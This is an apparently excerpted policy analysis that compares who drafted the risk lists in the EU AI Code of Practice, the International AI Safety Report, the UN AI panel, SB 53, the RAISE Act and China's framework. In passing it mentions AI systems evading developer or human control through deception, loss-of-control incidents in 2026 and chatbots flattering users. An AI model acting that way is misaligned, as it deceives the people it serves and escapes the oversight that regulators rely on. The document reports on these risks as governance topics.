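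The details changed a lot between drafts, which suggests the chairs were still making real decisions about them. In December they proposed that companies reassess a model during training at set milestones, such as every two- to four-fold increase in effective computing power. In the final text, companies choose their own trigger points and justify them. The chairs also dropped the second draft's numerical performance indicators.

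The rule on models similar to existing ones also expanded throughout the drafting. In November the chairs wrote only that a new model needs less scrutiny if it is much like one that companies have already released safely. By July this had become a formal test with its own appendix. A model may qualify as "similarly safe or safer" if, among other conditions, it scores no higher than a safe reference model on relevant benchmarks. Qualifying could save a company a good deal of work, so the people who wrote the test had more practical influence than anyone who only kept cyber offence on a list of risks.

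The Code specifies what companies must look for, and in some detail how, but it seldom sets a limit on acceptable risk. The chairs left the most consequential thresholds to the companies. Each provider must define tiers of risk, decide which levels are acceptable, and justify the choice to the AI Office. The December draft had gone a little further, with tiers on a "fixed and comparable scale" across companies where possible.

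One exception is the standard for protecting models from theft. The final text defines the relevant outside attackers as roughly ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to €1 million. This closely matches a definition in a May 2024 study by the think tank RAND on securing AI models, with the budget in euros instead of dollars. None of the 33 shared members co-wrote that study. The drafters evidently took a good definition from the published literature, as the small-field view would predict. A critic of Open Philanthropy's grants to RAND could cite the same definition, but only as another funding link.

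Shared experience, including time at the UK institute, probably influenced the Code's procedure more than its list of four risks. Several of the nine officers for the safety chapter had also published on testing models. The evidence is circumstantial, because people rarely cite sources for practical knowledge of testing.

The final text also requires companies, when they list possible risks, to take account of relevant information from the AI Office, the EU's scientific panel and any other initiative the Office endorses, such as the international network of safety institutes. Bengio, Anderljung and Samwald now sit on the scientific panel. They can no longer change the four risks, but the panel can give companies reasons to consider others.

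### How much was left to the chairs

| Part of the Code | Main earlier sources | Room left to the chairs |
|---|---|---|
| The four categories | Recital 110, G7 code, Bletchley Declaration, company frameworks | Little |
| Which risks to leave off the required list | Article 3(65), open to more than one reading | Considerable |
| Definitions | Mixed: the recital for CBRN, wider research for manipulation | Considerable |
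| Procedure | Company frameworks, Seoul commitments | Most |
| Acceptable levels of risk | None in the Act | Some, but the chairs passed the decision to companies |

The chairs had the discretion described in the table because the Commission allowed it. The AI Office could have taken the list away from them. In a box in the December draft, it noted that the definition of systemic risk has to be the same for all providers, including those that don't sign the Code, and that the list might therefore belong in its own guidelines. It eventually left the list in the Code, and the Commission and the AI Board then approved the text.

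### Records that would settle the question

The most useful document would be the earliest version of Working Group 2's list, from October or early November 2024, with a record of who wrote it. If the list began as a copy of the recital with items crossed out, a theory of carried framings would have little left to explain. If it began with the four risks and only later gained discrimination, that would point to its writers' outlook. Comments by Bengio or Privitera on the draft would show whether the Report's leaders had a say in a section that formally belonged to others.

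The period to examine for the move of discrimination is 19 December 2024 to 11 March 2025. Notes from the provider workshops would show whether a company asked for the change, and any legal advice from the AI Office would show whether the narrow reading of Article 3(65) came from the Commission's lawyers or from the chairs. The 336 submissions on the second draft would show which commenters wanted a shorter list. EU citizens and residents can ask the Commission for documents it holds, although it can refuse in order to protect commercial interests or its internal deliberations. The chairs' private notes and messages would be harder to obtain.

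Interviews with Samwald, Ziosi and Zacherl could fill some of the gaps, such as which texts they were working from in October 2024 and who first proposed dropping discrimination from the required list. People tend to remember their own reasons favorably, so the most useful answers would be those they could match to a dated draft.

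## The same people under other mandates, and the same risks without them

The Code's internal records may stay private for years, but public texts already allow two comparisons. The first is between texts that the same person worked on under different mandates. If Bengio leads two bodies with different instructions and both arrive at the same list of risks, his outlook probably shaped the lists more than the instructions did. The second is with instruments that none of the shared members formally drafted. If the same risks appear there, shared drafters were not necessary for them to be included.

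### How the Report narrowed between 2025 and 2026

The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report had sections on bias, privacy, copyright, the environment, market concentration and the gap between countries in AI research. The 2026 edition has none of them. Bengio and colleagues said they left them out because careful analysis is especially valuable at the frontier of AI, where uncertainty is high, and because other bodies, including the UN panel, were taking on the broader concerns. They also cited the Bletchley Declaration, in which governments had linked misuse, loss of control and cybersecurity to the frontier while recognising human rights, fairness and privacy as wider issues.

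The UN General Assembly created the panel on 26 August 2025, after the planning phase for Bengio's edition, in which his two advisers served from February to July. Governments had already promised a panel in the Global Digital Compact of 2024, so his team could have planned around it. The panel is a better explanation for the final division of labour than for who first suggested dropping those subjects. Bengio wrote that the change followed extensive consultation, but his foreword doesn't identify the people consulted.

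The timing also suggests a possible link with the EU Code. In March 2025, early in that planning phase, the Code's chairs moved discrimination from the required risks to the optional ones. Bengio and Privitera worked on both texts, which narrowed in the same direction within months of each other. The stated reasons differ, since the Code's chairs relied partly on the wording of the AI Act. But if the two men thought discrimination belonged in someone else's document, those reasons would matter less, and one might expect the next body Bengio led to leave it out too.

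### What Bengio's UN panel covered

The UN panel did not leave it out. In its July report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI sorted its findings into seven domains:

- AI science
- uses in fields such as health and farming
- economic effects
- security and the environment
- human rights and democracy
- culture and child safety
- governance

The Report's three-part division of risks is not among the headings.

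| Subject | Report, 2025 | Report, 2026 | UN panel, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Section | Section | Under security and agentic AI |
| Biological and chemical misuse | Section | Section | Brief, mostly as a gap in the evidence |
| Loss of control | Section | Section | Under security and agentic AI |
| Manipulation | Section | Section | Under human rights and democracy |
| Jobs | Section | Section | Under economic effects |
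| Bias and discrimination | Section | None | Under human rights |
| Privacy | Section | None | Under human rights |
| Environment | Section | None | Named in a domain heading |
| Market concentration | Section | None | One of eight main findings |
| Copyright | Section | None | In passing |
| Child safety | No separate section | No separate section | Named in a domain heading |

Much of the difference comes from the mandate, since the General Assembly had asked for an assessment of opportunities, risks and impacts, and for members from every region. The difference is clearest on biological and chemical misuse, which has its own section in the Report that Bengio had published five months earlier. The UN panel said it could not yet draw confident conclusions on the subject. It also treated malicious use of these technologies as outside its mandate where it concerns the military. Bengio's own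 view of the danger had presumably changed little between February and July.

Panel members with no role in the other instruments also shaped the text. The panel wrote at length about languages that AI serves badly, relying repeatedly on a 2026 paper co-written by one of its members, the Cambridge professor Anna Korhonen. It also cited a paper on African languages by another member, Tuka Alhanai. Part of one main finding covers children's rights, and the United Nations describes a third member, Sonia Livingstone, as an expert on that subject. Nine staff members from UN bodies served as rapporteurs, two of them from the human rights office.

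The phrase "evidence dilemma" is the best candidate for something that travelled from the Report to the UN. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI used it several times in its *Preliminary Report* and cited the 2026 Report for it. But the meaning changed, so if Bengio brought the framing to the UN, he did not keep control of it. Bengio and colleagues had warned against acting too early as well as too late. The panel's executive summary keeps only the danger of waiting, which is that the evidence may arrive too late to use. The governance chapter partly restores the other half by warning that acting now means deciding on insufficient science. The web page presenting the *Preliminary Report* calls the problem an "evidence challenge".

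The panel also had a practical reason to borrow. It first met in March 2026 and wrote its report within about three months. The Report, which synthesized nearly the same literature, had come out in February. The panel cited it for at least seven claims, on topics including AI's results in a mathematics competition and the weakness of existing governance tools. The panel's reference list has two entries for the Report, which suggests that more than one drafter added it independently.

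The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026) reports that Ressa told reporters the panel had required a broad scientific consensus before including a finding. If members applied that rule strictly, Bengio needed the agreement of many people who had never worked on the Report. He still had more influence than an ordinary member because he and Ressa ran the meetings, more than 60 of which were online.

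Bengio also helped present the results. The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*, a Reuters story, reports him saying that science could not guarantee that increasingly capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm. Only two of the panel's eight main findings are chiefly about measuring or controlling advanced models, so readers of the headlines would have thought the report was closer to the 2026 International AI Safety Report than it is. His co-chair Ressa also gave control a prominent place, telling reporters in her summary that the pace was not slowing, power was concentrating and control was not guaranteed.

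The panel's choice of subject for its first brief is harder to interpret. In July it named possible subjects, including the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments, and left room for pressing issues. In September it published a brief on loss of control instead. The breach of Hugging Face, which the brief assesses, happened in between, and a scientific panel on AI could hardly have ignored it. But Bengio has also worked on loss of control in the Report and the Code. The breach probably explains why loss of control came first if briefs on the environment and child safety follow, but the leadership's priorities become a likelier explanation if several more briefs concern frontier models.

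Critics who see a sponsored circle can now also cite the Byline Times journalist Nafeez Ahmed (2026), who alleged in September, in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Such ties are a reason for fuller disclosure, but to show that they affected the July report, a critic would have to point to a passage that suits the donors. Several passages don't obviously suit them, including the panel's statements that the public's assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill and that concentrated AI capabilities could undermine democratic accountability.

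### The EU panel's special meeting

The EU panel advises the AI Office, so its agenda is the nearest equivalent to a list of risks. It held a special meeting on 9 October 2026, and the European Commission listed the subjects as loss-of-control incidents, the monitorability of models (how well people can follow what a model is doing) and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable ones. All three fit the scope of the 2026 Report, and 11 of the panel's 60 members had a role in that Report or its predecessor.

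The Commission did not name the incidents. The most likely prompt was the series of incidents that summer, the best known of which was the Hugging Face breach in July. *EU technology chief warns of AI losing human control* (Cakirtekin, 2026) reports that on 25 August Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told the Finnish broadcaster Yle that the EU considered losing control of AI one of the most serious security risks. In mid-September the Commission was due to give the AI Board a technical briefing on recent AI incidents, according to *Βρυξέλλες*, a Greek news report on reporter.gr that drew on Politico. The special meeting came about three weeks later.

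Incidents alone don't explain the other items on the agenda. The members may also have wanted to discuss where the technology was heading. Recursive self-improvement is a research trend, and by September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were calling for slower development.

The Commission's interest in the subject also came before the panel. In March 2026, more than two months before the panel had any members, The Irish Times (2026) reported that the Commission had hired outside specialists, including METR, to help regulators recognise signs that a model might evade human oversight. METR, formerly ARC Evals, had been a partner of the UK's Taskforce, so the EU and the UK turned to the same testers as well as some of the same advisers. Counting the people on each list would miss this connection.

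The panel's legal mandate, like its membership, makes it likely to discuss loss of control. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, its alerts must concern a general-purpose model that poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. With the backing of a third of the members, a rapporteur can ask the Commission to request information from a company, and members can carry out model evaluations. A body with these powers would probably discuss loss of control in the autumn of 2026 whoever sat on it, so the meeting is weak evidence of its members' influence. A better comparison would need a body with the same mandate and different members.

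### Risk lists that shared members did not draft

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are narrower than any of the expert reports. Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must have done at least one of the following:

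- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

Three of the Code's four required risks are here in some form. Harmful manipulation is missing, as are bias, privacy and jobs.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a similar definition of "critical harm", which had a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries. Later amendments brought the Act, including its definition of catastrophic risk, close to SB 53. The final text is therefore poor evidence of a second, independent judgement about which risks matter.

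None of the 33 shared members sponsored either law. Scott Wiener wrote California's, and Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes sponsored New York's. But several shared members had worked on the California report, and Bengio publicly backed both SB 1047 and the RAISE Act. An affiliate of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored SB 1047, and the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, later reviewed the 2026 Report informally.

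The dates are better evidence than the names for where SB 53's list of risks came from. Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, three months before the interim edition of the International AI Safety Report, and the bill already covered mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and serious crimes by autonomous models. Even earlier, in October 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI had described the most worrying models as those that could help non-experts make CBRN weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. These are almost exactly the three subjects of SB 53, so most of its list could have been written from the order alone.

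Other bills have since addressed loss of control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), all at the testing organisation Apollo Research, noted that it is covered by SB 53, the EU Code and a bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. Their paper also offers policymakers tools for preparing for it. Charlotte Stix is a shared member, with roles in the 2026 Report and on the EU panel. Through papers like this, shared members can influence laws without sitting on the bodies that write them. This paper can only influence later measures, though, because the three it discusses came before it.

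The Chinese case is more independent. A national cybersecurity standards committee published version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025. The framework groups risks by whether they arise from the technology itself, its use or the wider consequences of that use. It covers cyberattacks, knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and AI that escapes human control. It also covers bias, employment and pressure on resources, so its range is closer to the 2025 Report's than to SB 53's. The third group somewhat resembles the Report's systemic risks, but people commonly think about widely used technologies in this way.

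Chinese experts who worked on the Report in 2026 included Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University, both senior advisers, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety in China, who was a writer. The Chinese government also nominated a member of the advisory panel. Any of them could have advised on the framework, but Chinese officials credited its drafting to a national cybersecurity centre, research institutes and companies without naming individuals, so comparing names can't show whether they did. Version 1.0 of the framework covered weapons and escape from human control in September 2024, before the first full edition of the Report, and China had signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023. Public sources are enough to explain why the framework covers the same dangers as the Report.

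The table shows how each case bears on whether the overlap reflects a community that carried its framings with it, a narrow and sponsored circle, or a small field working from common sources.

| Instrument | Shared members | Risks listed | View favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report, 2026 | Many, including the Chair | Misuse, malfunctions, jobs, human autonomy | Community or narrow circle, weakly |
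| UN panel, July 2026 | 5 of 40 | Most of the Report's risks, plus rights, children and the environment | Small field, moderately |
| EU panel, October 2026 | 13 of 60 | Loss of control, monitorability, recursive self-improvement | None |
| SB 53, 2025 | None as sponsors; some advised the governor | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and other autonomous crimes, loss of control | Small field, weakly |
| RAISE Act, as amended | None as sponsors | Nearly the same as SB 53 | Small field, very weakly |
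| Chinese framework 2.0, 2025 | None named | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, bias, jobs, resources | Small field, moderately |

The Chinese row is the most useful of the cases without shared members, because its drafters answered to a different government and probably did not depend on the American donors whom critics have in mind. The UN row is about as useful, since a closed circle led by Bengio would be unlikely to restore subjects that his own Report had just dropped. No row can be explained only by a sponsored circle. The 2026 Report comes closest, but a group with common priorities and no common funder could have narrowed it in the same way.

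### Common words and separate rules

Agreement about the names of the risks has not produced common rules. The UN panel wrote in July that national approaches were fragmented, that some countries had passed AI laws with contradictory requirements, and that there were no comparable standards for evaluating models. It counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, mostly used by companies, and found that they rarely measure real-world effects. The shared vocabulary is also shared mainly among countries that take part in the main discussions of AI governance, and the panel cited a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, do not.

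The Code, SB 53 and the UN panel all use the term "loss of control", but the Code requires companies to assess the risk, SB 53 mostly requires them to disclose how they manage it, and the UN panel can only describe it. According to reporter.gr, Virkkunen said in September that EU law already required companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to assess and limit the risk, but that this was not the case globally.

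Even shared terms sometimes differ in meaning. The AI Act and the International AI Safety Report already used "systemic risk" in different senses, and the UN panel added a third by applying the term to chatbots that flatter their users and to the unpredictable behaviour of many AI agents together.

This counts against the strongest version of the community view, that the experts narrow the choice of remedies as well as name the risks. It doesn't refute Haas, who never expected expertise to override power. Two years is also a short time for common rules to develop.

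### Records that would separate people from mandates

The most useful records for the Report are the planning papers from February to July 2025. If governments or readers of the first edition proposed dropping bias and privacy, the resemblance to the Code is probably a coincidence. If Bengio or Privitera proposed it while they were revising the Code, it would be the best example of the community view outside California.

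At the UN, the outline that members discussed in the spring of 2026 would show which subjects were there from the beginning and which ones particular members brought. A record of who proposed the loss-of-control brief, and whether anyone preferred another subject, would help to interpret the September choice. It is unclear whether the EU panel's members or the Commission asked for the special meeting. Early drafts of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, with the letters that advocates sent to their sponsors, could show whether a shared member proposed any part of the definitions. In China, the overlap is unknown, and even a partial list of the people who worked on the framework would make it possible to begin counting it.

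Some of the evidence will come without any disclosure. The UN panel's next annual report is due in time for a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027, and its members will have had far longer to write it than the three months they had in 2026. If the phrases they took from the Report no longer appear, they probably borrowed them because they were rushed. A new chair for the International AI Safety Report would be an even better test, because the person would change while the mandate and the published research stayed much the same.
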